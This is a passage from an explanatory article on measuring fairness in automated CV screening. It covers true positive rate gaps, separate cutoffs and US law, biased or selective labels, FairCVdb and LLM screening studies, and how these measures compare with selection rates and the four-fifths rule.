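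Robert Long argued in the same year that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. A similar doubt arises about the TPR, although it concerns the other kind of error. A program that always gives the same answer to the same CV either passes a particular qualified woman or rejects her, so a TPR of 60% is not her individual chance of getting through. The figure depends on the mix of CVs that qualified women sent in as well as on how the program treats them.

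Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes can have exactly the same joint distribution of score, group and outcome. In a CV-screening version of their example, one program scores a work sample and then adds points for a hobby that is common among men, because men in the past data succeeded more often. Another program scores only relevant experience, which directly affects success and which the men in the pool happen to have more of. Most people would call the first program discriminatory but hesitate to say the same of the second. A TPR gap is calculated from the joint distribution, so it cannot distinguish the two programs.

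The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended the use of error rates in 2020. She argued that a score's equal accuracy for two groups is relevant to what a decision-maker should believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about what to do. She therefore gave weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In her view, a difference in this ratio between the groups does not by itself make a decision unfair, but it is a reason to suspect unfairness.

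Hellman's defence isn't specific to the TPR gap. In the invented pool, there are 40 false positives and 40 false negatives among women, and 30 false positives and 50 false negatives among men. If anything, the higher ratio of false positives to false negatives among women suggests that the screener accepts a greater risk of wrongly passing women than men, which is the opposite of what the TPR gap suggests. Someone who accepts Hellman's reasoning still has to explain why wrong rejections deserve separate attention.

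In 1989, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. The committee's chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* includes a study of 136 working carpenters who took the test and were rated by their supervisors. Among the carpenters rated good, 60 of 71 white workers (85%) passed the test, but only 8 of 16 Black workers (50%) did. The committee did not think the test underestimated Black workers' job performance; in the wider data, it slightly overestimated it, if anything. An imperfect test wrongly rejects capable people with low scores, whatever their race, and Black workers scored lower on average.

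It still judged the result unfair, because the failings of a test should not fall most heavily on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination. The argument in steps left out this reason. A tester who divided applicants by handedness, or by the typeface of their CVs, would also find TPR gaps, but few people would say that the screener had wronged left-handers. A gap between women and men is more serious if it adds to disadvantages that women already face in the job market, or results from them. With this reason added, it is plausible to infer a wrong from a group's TPR, but the inference now depends on facts about society that testing the screener cannot establish.

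Hardt and colleagues offer the criterion as a way to find problems that someone who knows the field should then investigate. They do not regard meeting it as proof of fairness, or failing it as proof of unfairness.

### Closing the gap with separate cutoffs

If a screener gives scores, an employer can remove the gap by using a different cutoff for each gender, without changing the screener. Cole describes how to calculate the cutoffs. The employer picks a cutoff for one group, works out that group's TPR, and finds the cutoff that gives the other group the same TPR. It then counts how many people would pass and repeats the process until the number matches the places available.

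Hardt and colleagues use the same idea without a fixed number of places. For each group, they plot the TPR against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff, which gives an ROC curve. Any TPR corresponds to a point on each group's curve, and so to a cutoff for that group. The employer decides how much weight to give each kind of error and searches for the TPR with the lowest weighted total of errors.

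Suppose the screener in the invented pool scores CVs out of 100 and uses a cutoff of 60. The table adds two alternatives that also pass 280 people.

| | Cutoff for women | Cutoff for men | Qualified women passed | Qualified men passed | Unqualified women passed | Unqualified men passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same cutoff** | 60 | 60 | 60 / 100 | 150 / 200 | 40 / 300 | 30 / 400 |
| **Equal TPR** | 52 | 64 | 69 / 100 | 138 / 200 | 64 / 300 | 9 / 400 |
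| **Equal FPR** | 63 | 58 | 55 / 100 | 155 / 200 | 30 / 300 | 40 / 400 |

Cutoffs of 52 for women and 64 for men close the gap, with both TPRs at 69%. Nine more qualified women and twelve fewer qualified men pass, so the employer interviews three fewer qualified people overall. If it could hold 60 more interviews, it might lower the women's cutoff to 47 and leave the men's at 60, so that no man would lose an interview. If 75 qualified and 85 unqualified women then passed, both TPRs would be 75%.

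Adding points to one group's scores has the same effect as lowering its cutoff. The National Research Council committee calculated how many points its version of the rule requires. Let *m* be the difference between the groups' average test scores, in standard deviations, and let *r* be the correlation between test score and job performance within each group. If the test predicts performance equally well for both groups, their average performance differs by *rm*. That difference in performance accounts for *r* × *rm* of the difference in scores. The remaining (1 − *r*²)*m* is the score difference between people in the two groups who perform equally well, and this is the adjustment. With a correlation of 0.3, which is typical for the test, the adjustment removes 91% of the difference in average scores. A perfect test would need no adjustment. This matches Cole's principle that the institution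 must compensate more when the test is worse.

Giving qualified people equal chances can come at a modest cost. Hardt and colleagues applied several rules to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing four racial groups and assuming a lender who profits when fewer than 18% of borrowers default. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white people who would have. Separate cutoffs that gave equal chances to those who would repay earned 92.8%, while separate cutoffs that approved the same share of each group earned 69.8%. These figures are for lending, and an employer's costs could be quite different. Hardt and colleagues also advise adjusting cutoffs only when collecting better data and using better features is no longer an option.

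Gottfredson objects that separate cutoffs help the wrong people. They are justified as a way to help capable applicants with low scores, but the employer can't identify these people, so it lowers the cutoff for the whole group, which benefits those who scored just below the old one. In the invented pool, the new cutoff lets in the 33 women who scored between 52 and 60, of whom nine are qualified. The screener still rejects another 31 qualified women, who scored below 52.

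### Equal chances for the unqualified

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick raised a more basic difficulty in 1976. If fairness means that successful people in each group have equal chances of selection, then by the same logic unsuccessful people in each group should have equal chances of rejection. These two conditions usually require different cutoffs, so an employer who satisfies one will usually violate the other. Gottfredson reports this conflict as proof that the rule contradicts itself.

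In the table above, closing the gap in either true or false positive rates widens the other. Under a single cutoff, 13% of unqualified women get through, compared with 8% of unqualified men. To close the TPR gap, the employer must lower the women's cutoff, and the false positive rates become 21% for women and 2% for men. To equalise the false positive rates, it must raise the women's cutoff to 63, which widens the TPR gap from −15 to −22.5 points.

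Gottfredson found something similar when she estimated the effect of giving Black carpenters extra points. Enough points for 14 of the 16 good Black carpenters to pass would also let 17 of the 29 rated poor pass, up from five. The false positive rate for Black carpenters would rise from 17% to 59%, while the rate for white carpenters would stay at 45%. Among the Black carpenters who passed, the proportion of good workers would fall from 62% to 45%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the groups are small and she worked from the counts in the table, not from individual scores, but the changes are in the direction that Petersen and Novick's objection implies.

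As Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, Petersen and Novick were also wrong to claim that both demands can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates. A screener could pass 70% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants of each gender, even though a quarter of the women and a third of the men in the pool are qualified. In the example, the women's scores aren't accurate enough for this, as no cutoff passes 70 qualified women and only 30 unqualified ones. An employer that wants both kinds of equality needs a score that better separates qualified from unqualified women, which is the improvement Hardt and colleagues hope to encourage.

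The criterion Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 has the same problem as equal TPRs. It requires the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. *Definition and measurement of selection bias* (2006) explains that a procedure that meets this condition will usually fail the corresponding one for rejection, which requires the number rejected from each group to be proportional to the number who would fail.

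Defenders of equal opportunity can answer that the symmetry is false because only qualified applicants have a claim to be passed. On this view, mistakenly passing unqualified women and men at different rates wrongs nobody. This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it does not show that the effects on unqualified applicants are harmless. Some will spend time on interviews that lead nowhere, and some may get the job and fail at it, a harm that Cole recognised. An unqualified man with a score of 58 may also ask why a woman with the same score and no better prospects got an interview and he did not.

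Qualified men have a stronger complaint, since twelve of them lose interviews they would have had under a single cutoff. Gottfredson accused the National Research Council committee of giving no weight to the applicants its adjustments would displace. She thought that anyone proposing such a trade should assign an explicit value to each kind of correct and incorrect decision for each group, then choose the procedure with the highest expected total. Petersen and Novick had also come to prefer that approach.

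In the invented pool, the separate cutoffs spare nine qualified women a wrong rejection but cause twelve qualified men to be wrongly rejected. Even if interviews cost nothing, this reduces the total harm only if wrongly rejecting a woman counts as more than a third worse than wrongly rejecting a man. Someone who believes that women already face more such rejections elsewhere might accept that weighting. Others may care about how evenly the harm is shared rather than the total. But someone who weights every wrong rejection equally and cares only about the total should prefer the single cutoff here.

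### Why US law bars separate cutoffs

The US tried adjusted scores on a large scale before banning them. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked each test-taker against others of the same racial or ethnic group and referred people to employers by that ranking. In Gottfredson's example from one family of jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Many employers made similar adjustments in the 1980s. According to *Title VII* (Blakely, 2015), this was the easiest way for some of them to avoid claims of disparate impact, meaning that their tests disproportionately excluded one group.

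Critics saw the practice as discrimination against everyone whose score did not go up. The Justice Department threatened to sue, and in 1986 the Employment Service agreed to stop expanding the system until the National Research Council had reviewed it. The council's committee recommended in 1989 that some form of adjustment continue, but Congress outlawed it two years later. According to Gottfredson, who had campaigned against the practice, the sponsors of the 1991 civil rights bill were struggling to deny that it would lead to hiring quotas, and they gave in to pressure for a ban once the public learned of the adjustments.

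Although the dispute was about race, the ban also covers sex. Section (l) of the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* forbids employers to change the results of "employment related tests" because of an applicant's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both adjusted scores and "different cutoff scores", such as 52 for women and 64 for men. The Texas Labor Code's *Prohibition Against Discriminatory Use of Test Scores* contains the same ban and adds age and disability to the list.

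The section doesn't define "employment related tests", so an employer might argue that a CV score is not one. That argument would probably not make separate cutoffs lawful, because another part of the same section generally makes an employment practice unlawful if sex was a motivating factor in it, even when other factors also played a part. Hellman maintains that US law leaves designers more room than many assume to use protected characteristics to make algorithms fairer, but the section's wording leaves little room for separate cutoffs in hiring.

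Some employers turned to banding, which treats all scores within a range as equal. Blakely describes it as a way around the ban on adjusting scores. Gottfredson says that only one form of banding removes most of the difference between groups, the one in which employers choose minority candidates first within each band. An employer that chose women first within a band would again be deciding by sex.

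Section (l) bars an employer from changing test results by sex, but it doesn't stop the employer from calculating a TPR for each sex and acting on what it finds. For example, the employer can replace a keyword rule that misses many qualified women with a better rule for everyone. Unlike a separate cutoff for women, the new rule could also let through qualified men whom the old one rejected.

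## Who counts as qualified

Calculating the gap of −15 points in the invented pool requires knowing that 100 women and 200 men are qualified. In a real test, nobody knows these numbers. The tester instead uses a *label*, a record that stands in for whether someone is truly qualified, such as whether a past recruiter hired them. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many fairness measures assume the labels are right. Papers often mention that the labels might be biased, but few measure the bias.

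### How wrong labels can reverse the gap

Suppose the labels come from past recruiters who judged the men correctly but failed to recognise 40 of the 100 qualified women. The tester then counts only 60 women as qualified, and the measured gap depends on which 40 the recruiters missed.

| Qualified women the recruiters missed | Women labelled qualified | Of these, passed by the screener | Women's measured TPR | Measured gap |
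|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | −15 points |
| The 40 whom the screener rejects | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | +25 points |
| 40 at random | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | −15 points |
| 40 of the 60 whom the screener passes | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | −42 points |

In the second row, the recruiters and the screener overlook the same women. Every woman labelled qualified gets through, compared with 75% of the men, so the tester reports a 25-point advantage for women. But the screener rejects 40 of the 100 women who are actually qualified, as before.

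Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, work out how far such errors can move the result. They study tools that predict reoffending, where the label is an arrest and some offenders are never arrested, but the arithmetic is the same. Let TP and FN be the measured numbers of qualified women passed and rejected, and let H be the number of qualified women whom the labels miss. If the labels never count an unqualified woman as qualified, then:

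FN / (TP + FN + H) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + H) / (TP + FN + H)

In the second row of the table, TP is 60, FN is 0 and H is 40. The actual false negative rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.40, and the actual gap anywhere from +25 to −15 points. The tester doesn't know H either, but can try plausible values. Fogliato and colleagues try the value that would give two racial groups the same rate of reoffending. In the invented pool, 15% of women and 33% of men are qualified according to the labels. If the base rates were equal, the recruiters would have missed about 73 qualified women, and the women's TPR could be as low as 0.45.

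The measured TPR is too high if the missed women are less likely to pass the screener than the women the recruiters recognised, and too low if they are more likely to pass. An overestimate is more likely when a developer has trained the screener on the same recruiters' decisions, because the screener learns to select for what those recruiters looked for.

Random errors distort the test less, as the third row shows, but they can ruin the screener. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models a biased hiring manager who randomly labels some qualified members of one group as negatives. If more than half of that group's good CVs are labelled negative, the classifier that best fits the labels rejects all of those CVs. A tester would notice this immediately because the group's measured TPR would be zero.

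*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) notes that such errors tend to persist because the employer never sees how the women it rejected would have performed.

### Where labels come from

The simplest label counts the employer's past hires as qualified and everyone else as unqualified. It misses qualified people who turned down an offer, lost to a stronger candidate, or were misjudged by a recruiter. If the invented pool competed for 20 jobs and every hire was qualified, this label would mark 280 qualified people as unqualified. The "TPR" would then be the share of past hires whom the screener would also pass, which measures agreement with earlier decisions. If those decisions favoured women whose CVs resembled men's, and the screener does the same, the test will understate the disadvantage of other qualified women.

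**Recruiter ratings.** Recruiters can rate every applicant, including those who never got an interview, but their ratings can be wrong. If they undervalue the same women as the screener does, the measured gap shrinks or reverses, as in the worked example. The gap can also shrink if they overrate men. Suppose recruiters label 40 randomly chosen unqualified men as qualified, and the screener passes only three of them. The men's measured TPR falls from 75% to 153/240, or 64%, and the gap shrinks from −15 to −4 points because the screener correctly rejected 37 of the overrated men. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that when labels are wrong at different rates in different groups, a classifier can satisfy a fairness rule on the recorded labels but violate it on the true labels.

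Hiding names from the raters removes one source of bias, though a CV may reveal gender in other ways. If the tester has reliable outcomes for some applicants, comparing the ratings with those outcomes can expose bias in the raters. *Fairness On The Ground* adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, for this purpose.

**Later job performance** is closer to what an employer wants to predict, but it exists only for people who got the job, and it usually comes from a manager's review. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a CV screener to predict performance reviews and then checks its fairness against the same reviews. Research has found that reviews are often discriminatory, with scores for some groups both too low and less accurate. The screener can learn this bias and still pass the check, because the check uses the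 same reviews as its standard. For example, if managers underrate women with a certain kind of career, the screener will reject such women, and the check will not count most of them as qualified.

The employer can also affect performance itself. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank whose interest rates change borrowers' chances of repaying. Similarly, an employer that gives women less training or worse assignments could make capable recruits perform poorly, and they would then be labelled unqualified even though the employer caused the poor performance.

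**Stated occupation.** De-Arteaga and colleagues use the occupation in a person's online biography as the label, so everyone who works as a surgeon counts as a qualified surgeon. This leaves out people who could do the job but never got it. If employers kept out women with unconventional backgrounds, the women who remain may be easier for a screener to recognise, which would make their TPR higher than that of all qualified women.

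**Constructed CVs.** A researcher can write CVs for invented applicants that meet or miss a job's listed requirements, and so decide in advance who is qualified. The women's and men's CVs usually differ only in signs of gender, so the measured gap understates any real disadvantage that comes from other differences between women's and men's CVs.

These labels all tend to hide a gap when the screener repeats the label's mistakes. Measures that rely less on labels are less prone to this problem. Fawkes and colleagues found at least one serious measurement or selection problem in each of 14 standard datasets, then calculated how far such problems could shift common fairness measures. Equal selection rates, which require no label of who is qualified, were the most robust. Many of the other measures could take such a wide range of values under realistic errors that they were uninformative.

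### When performance is known only for people who were hired

Even with a perfect label, such as a fair work trial, the selective-labels problem remains if the employer gives the trial only to people earlier recruiters chose. Fawkes and colleagues argue that a test should cover at least the population the screener will be used on. A TPR based on these trial results covers only the part of that population that earlier recruiters selected.

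Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show how measuring only the candidates recruiters selected can hide a gap. If recruiters were stricter with women, the women they selected will tend to have stronger CVs than qualified women in general, so a larger share of them will pass the new screener. In the invented pool, for example, half the qualified women might have had a career break, and recruiters might rarely have selected women with a break for the trial.

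| | Qualified women | Passed by the screener | Given a trial in the past | Of these, passed by the screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No career break** | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| **Career break** | 50 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| **All** | 100 | 60 | 50 | 39 |

Among the women with trial results, the TPR is 39/50, or 78%. If the men's TPR is still 75%, the measured gap is +3 points instead of −15. An employer that adjusted the screener until this gap was zero would make it harsher on women.

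Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in data on New York's stop-and-frisk policing. They built a model to decide whom to stop and adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they estimated the rates for the city's whole population, the rate was still 11% for white people but 14% to 20% for the other groups.

#### Filling the gaps by assumption

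The tester can correct the figure by giving more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the labelled data. Recruiters gave a trial to 80% of the women without a career break, so each woman tried from that group counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. They gave a trial to 20% of the women with a break, so each woman tried from that group counts as five. The weighted TPR is (36 × 1.25 + 3 × 5) / (40 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) = 60/100, which is correct. But the result for half the qualified women depends on only ten people.

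Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, instead predict the missing labels. They fit a model to the people with known outcomes and use it to estimate µ, each person's probability of a positive outcome, for everybody. Applied to a screener that passes or rejects each CV, their formula becomes:

TPR of women = (sum of µ over women who pass) / (sum of µ over all women)

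They tried the approach on 7,414 personal loan applications at an Australian bank, which had funded 45% of them. Nobody knows whether the other applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and outcomes from models of the real data, which let them compare results for funded applicants with results for all applicants. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the disparities between applicants from disadvantaged areas and the rest, whichever method had produced the credit model.

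Both corrections need the same two conditions. Applicants with the same recorded information must be equally likely to be qualified whether or not recruiters selected them. This fails if recruiters relied on something the data don't contain, such as a phone call. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of selection. If an old keyword filter rejected everyone with a career break, the data contain no outcomes for such people. Giving the trial to a random sample of rejected applicants satisfies both conditions by design.

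#### Setting bounds

Without any assumptions, we may learn almost nothing about the gap from the data. Suppose the employer in the invented pool has interviewed the 280 people who passed but knows nothing about the 300 women and 420 men who were rejected, so that anywhere from none to all of those rejected could be qualified. The women's TPR is then between 0.17 and 1.00, the men's is between 0.26 and 1.00, and the gap could be anything from −83 to +74 percentage points.

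Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, allow assumptions between this extreme and the assumption that selected and rejected people with the same records are alike. The tester states how much the two groups might differ, and the method calculates the lowest and highest TPR possible within that limit. As a simplified example using the invented pool, suppose the employer has good reason to think that between 10% and 15% of the rejected applicants of each gender are qualified. The gap must then be between −21 and −4 points, so it is negative, though its exact size is uncertain.

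We can also work backwards to find the assumption that would make the gap zero. If 50 of the 420 rejected men are qualified, the gap is zero only if 20 of the 300 rejected women are. Someone who knows the applicants can then judge whether it is plausible that 7% of the rejected women are qualified, compared with 12% of the rejected men.

Outside information can narrow the range. Rambachan and colleagues discuss outcomes available for everyone, such as a loan applicant's record on other debts. A hiring equivalent might be whether a rejected applicant later did the same job elsewhere. They also consider random assignment of applications to hiring managers. Each manager then gets a similar mix of applicants, so a lenient one who selects 60% leaves fewer outcomes unknown than a strict one who selects 20%.

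The newest work still needs assumptions. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) can sometimes prove that an existing algorithm is needlessly inaccurate or unfair, whatever the missing labels are. But for that result they measure fairness by selection rates, which are known for everyone. For measures that depend on the missing labels, they assume, like Coston and colleagues, that selection depended only on recorded information.

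The problem is harder when an agency has to decide whom an intervention would help. Kallus and Zhou (2019) study this case in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, using French data on job training. Nobody can observe how the same person would do both with and without the training, so even a randomised experiment does not reveal who benefited. They can calculate the TPRs if the training never harms anyone's prospects, but only bounds on them if it sometimes does. Hiring is easier because an employer can give a rejected applicant the trial and learn whether she is qualified.

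### The same CVs with blind and biased scores

Datasets rarely have both biased and unbiased labels for the same applicants. FairCVdb, which *Addressing Bias in LLMs* uses, has both because its 24,000 profiles are synthetic. Its creators calculated a "blind" score for each profile from education, experience and other competencies, using weights chosen by human-resources experts. They then produced a second set of scores with a penalty for women.

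The researchers trained screeners on each set of scores, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa to process the short biography in each profile. Each screener shortlisted 500 candidates from a validation set. The researchers counted the 500 candidates with the highest blind scores as qualified, and half of these were women.

| Language model | Scores used for training | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Gap |
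|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | Blind | 79.6% | 76.8% | +2.8 points |
| **BERT** | Biased | 54.8% | 87.6% | −32.8 points |
| **RoBERTa** | Blind | 77.2% | 74.0% | +3.2 points |
| **RoBERTa** | Biased | 56.0% | 83.6% | −27.6 points |

The list of competencies did not include gender, so the screeners must have inferred it from the biographies. Training on biased scores also lowered the share of all qualified candidates on the shortlist, from 78% to 71% with BERT and from 75% to 70% with RoBERTa.

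The study measures TPR only against the blind scores. An employer would normally have only biased scores, and would probably test the screener against the same kind of score it was trained on. A screener that reproduced the biased scores perfectly would then have a TPR of 100% for both genders, and so no gap.

Checking the quality of the people on the shortlist would mislead the employer further. The figures for the biased BERT screener imply that it shortlisted 153 women, of whom 137 were qualified (90%), and 347 men, of whom 219 were qualified (63%). The women look better because they had to meet a higher standard. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that the same effect can reverse a bias. If a prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of a group, an algorithm trained on the performance of those hires will overestimate the group's other applicants and favour them.

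The researchers also tried to remove gender from the screeners while still training them on the biased scores. Masking names and gendered words brought the gap to between +2 and +3 points. Training the screeners to discard information about gender left a gap of −7 points but found more of the qualified candidates overall. The researchers needed the blind scores to judge which method worked better.

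### CVs built to differ by a known amount

Castleman and colleagues avoid all human judgements of applicants. They object to using recruiters' ratings or past hires as the standard because both can contain the recruiters' errors and biases. They also cite an investigation of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, which found that only one had published studies of whether its models were valid.

The researchers collected 186 job advertisements from the recruitment platform Greenhouse, covering 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales. A language model sorted the qualifications in each advertisement into required and preferred, then wrote a base CV with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. It made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet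 4 each wrote a set of CVs, in case a screener favoured its own writing. The researchers checked a sample by hand, removed four faulty pairs, and filtered out pairs with only trivial differences.

One candidate counts as better than another only if she has all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. This avoids having to decide whether, say, a degree is worth more than two years' experience. Two candidates are equal if their relevant qualifications are identical. The models compared CVs in pairs and could choose either candidate or abstain, which gives two measures:

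- *Criterion validity* is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate.
- *Discriminant validity* is the share of equal pairs in which the model abstains, when the two CVs differ only in wording and in signs of race or gender.

The table gives the results for nine models released in 2024 and 2025. In each range, the lower figure is for CVs written by Claude and the higher figure is for CVs written by Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

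| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three apart | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| **GPT-5** | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| **DeepSeek 3.1** | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
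| **GPT-4o mini** | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Neither measure is enough alone. A model that always abstained would have a discriminant validity of 100% and a criterion validity of zero. Llama 3.3 70B tended to abstain. It rarely chose between equal candidates, but when one was better by a single qualification, it chose correctly no more than half the time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose someone, even when the candidates were equal.

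Criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average on pairs built from real software engineers' CVs posted on Reddit, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Where the extra qualification was only in the CV's summary, the models chose correctly about two thirds of the time.

#### From pairs to a TPR gap

Criterion validity is a kind of TPR if the better candidate in each pair counts as qualified and being chosen counts as passing. The TPR gap would then be the difference in criterion validity between pairs where the better candidate is a woman and pairs where the better candidate is a man.

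Castleman and colleagues report a similar measure, the *over-assessment* rate, which is the share of unequal pairs in which the model fails to choose the better candidate. They list this rate under the weaker candidate's group. If a model errs in 20% of pairs where the woman is better and 10% of pairs where the man is better, it chooses the better women 80% of the time and the better men 90%, a gap of −10 points. An over-assessment table would list the 20% under men, because the model overrated them, so a high rate for men means that the model often fails to choose the better woman.

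When names indicated race and gender, the over-assessment rates were 39% for white men, 42% for white women, 44% for Black men and 46% for Black women. If anything, this suggests that the models overrated weaker women slightly more often than weaker men. But the figures can't be converted into a gap between women and men, because some pairs compared two women or two men of different races. Abstentions are also counted as errors, although an abstention doesn't necessarily reject anyone.

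Comparing two candidates also doesn't test either one against a fixed standard. If one meets all the requirements and the other has a preferred qualification as well, both are qualified, and a screener with room for both should pass both. To measure an ordinary TPR, a tester could ask the screener to pass or reject each base CV individually, since the base CVs meet every requirement by design.

#### Limits of constructed CVs

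Castleman and colleagues treat passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A model that fails to notice a missing requirement is unreliable, but one that passes may still misjudge real applicants, who seldom differ only in that one has extra qualifications. The tests also rely on CVs written by language models and cover only Black and white women and men.

Even a constructed label can be wrong. In one pair, the candidate labelled stronger had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counts as an error in the study. But the advertisement asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a recruiter might reasonably have considered the candidates equal if both had the experience. In another pair, the only difference was a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", which is weak evidence that someone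 would do the job better.

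## Comparison with selection rates and the four-fifths rule

An employer with no reliable label can still compare the share of all women who pass with the share of all men who pass. *Demographic parity* is the criterion that these two selection rates should be equal:

P(passed | woman) = P(passed | man)

Equal opportunity differs only in adding "qualified" after each vertical bar.

The usual measure of departure from demographic parity is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the US, the *four-fifths rule* treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages one group. The screener in the invented pool passes 100 of 400 women (25%) and 180 of 600 men (30%). Its impact ratio is 0.83, so it satisfies the rule, even though its TPR gap is −15 points.

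### How the two measures disagree

A group's selection rate depends on three other rates:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The selection rate for women in the pool is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.133, or 15% from qualified women plus 10% from unqualified women, which totals 25%. For men, it is 0.333 × 0.75 + 0.667 × 0.075, or 25% plus 5%, which totals 30%. If the screener passed only the qualified people counted here, the selection rates would be ten points apart. But it also passes unqualified women at a higher rate than unqualified men, which halves the difference to five points.

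The table compares this screener with four others.

| Screener | Women passed (qualified + unqualified) | Men passed (qualified + unqualified) | Selection rates, women and men | Impact ratio | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 60 + 40 | 150 + 30 | 25%, 30% | 0.83 | −15 points |
| **No unqualified men** | 60 + 40 | 150 + 0 | 25%, 25% | 1.00 | −15 points |
| **20 more unqualified women** | 60 + 60 | 150 + 30 | 30%, 30% | 1.00 | −15 points |
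| **No qualified women** | 0 + 100 | 180 + 0 | 25%, 30% | 0.83 | −90 points |
| **Perfect** | 100 + 0 | 200 + 0 | 25%, 33% | 0.75 | 0 |

An employer that stopped passing unqualified men would reach exact parity in selection rates without helping any of the 40 qualified women whom the screener rejects. Passing another 20 unqualified women would also equalize the rates, and it is an easy way to improve an audit result. The fourth screener rejects every qualified woman but has the same selection rates as the original.

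The perfect screener fails the four-fifths rule because the base rates differ. To raise the impact ratio to 0.80, the employer would have to pass 7 unqualified women or reject 13 qualified men.

The TPR gap and the four-fifths rule can disagree even when base rates are equal. Suppose 30% of each gender were qualified and the screener passed 10% of the unqualified people in each. With TPRs of 60% and 75%, the selection rates would be 25% and 29.5%, an impact ratio of 0.85. The TPR gap would be the sole cause of the difference in selection rates, but the screener would still satisfy the rule because most applicants are unqualified, and unqualified women and men pass at the same rate.

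### The case for selection rates

Selection rates remain popular with regulators and auditors partly because they require no label of who is qualified. The tester needs only each applicant's gender and the screener's decision.

Selection rates can also expose unfairness in the definition of "qualified". Suppose the employer in the invented pool requires an unbroken work history, which the job does not need. Of the people who could do the job, 40 of the 100 women and 160 of the 200 men have one. If the employer counts only those 200 people as qualified, a screener that passes all of them and no one else has a TPR of 100% for both genders. But its selection rates are 10% for women and 27% for men, an impact ratio of 0.38, which would lead an auditor to ask why the employer has the rule. If everyone who could do the job counts as qualified, the TPRs are 40% for women and 80% for men.

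US disparate impact law began with a case of this kind, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court found that neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and that both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Treating the diploma as part of being qualified would have hidden the problem.

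Another argument for parity applies even if the label is perfectly accurate. Fewer women in a pool may be qualified because employers or colleges have denied women the training or experience that the job requires. A screener with no TPR gap passes that disadvantage on. Someone who thinks employers should help to correct it has a reason to want more equal selection rates, even if this means interviewing some women who do not yet meet the standard. The argument is fairly good where a recruit can learn the missing skills in a few weeks. It is much weaker where the job requires years of training, because interviewing someone without a medical degree for a surgeon's post does not help her.

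Many people use the impact ratio without treating equal selection rates as the goal. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defends disparate-impact law as a protection for qualified workers, and thinks any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, a low impact ratio is a reason to examine the screener, and the wrong lies in rejecting people who could do the job. The TPR gap measures that wrong more directly, if the tester can identify those people.

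### Comparing similar applicants

*Conditional demographic parity* is a middle course. It requires equal selection rates among applicants whom the tester regards as comparable:

P(passed | woman, Q) = P(passed | man, Q)

Here Q is the comparable set. The criterion is ordinary demographic parity if Q contains every applicant, and equal opportunity if Q contains exactly the people who could do the job. In practice, Q is usually defined by something in the employer's records, such as a degree, a licence or an occupation.

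Suppose 200 women and 300 men in the invented pool have the degree that the job requires, and that these include everyone who is qualified. The screener passes 90 of the women (45%) and 165 of the men (55%), a ratio of 0.82. The ratio is 0.83 for all applicants and 0.80 for qualified applicants. Conditioning on the degree moves the ratio closer to the ratio of TPRs because it removes many unqualified applicants. However, if the job didn't need a degree, conditioning on it would leave out the women whom the requirement had excluded.

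#### The Jobindex study

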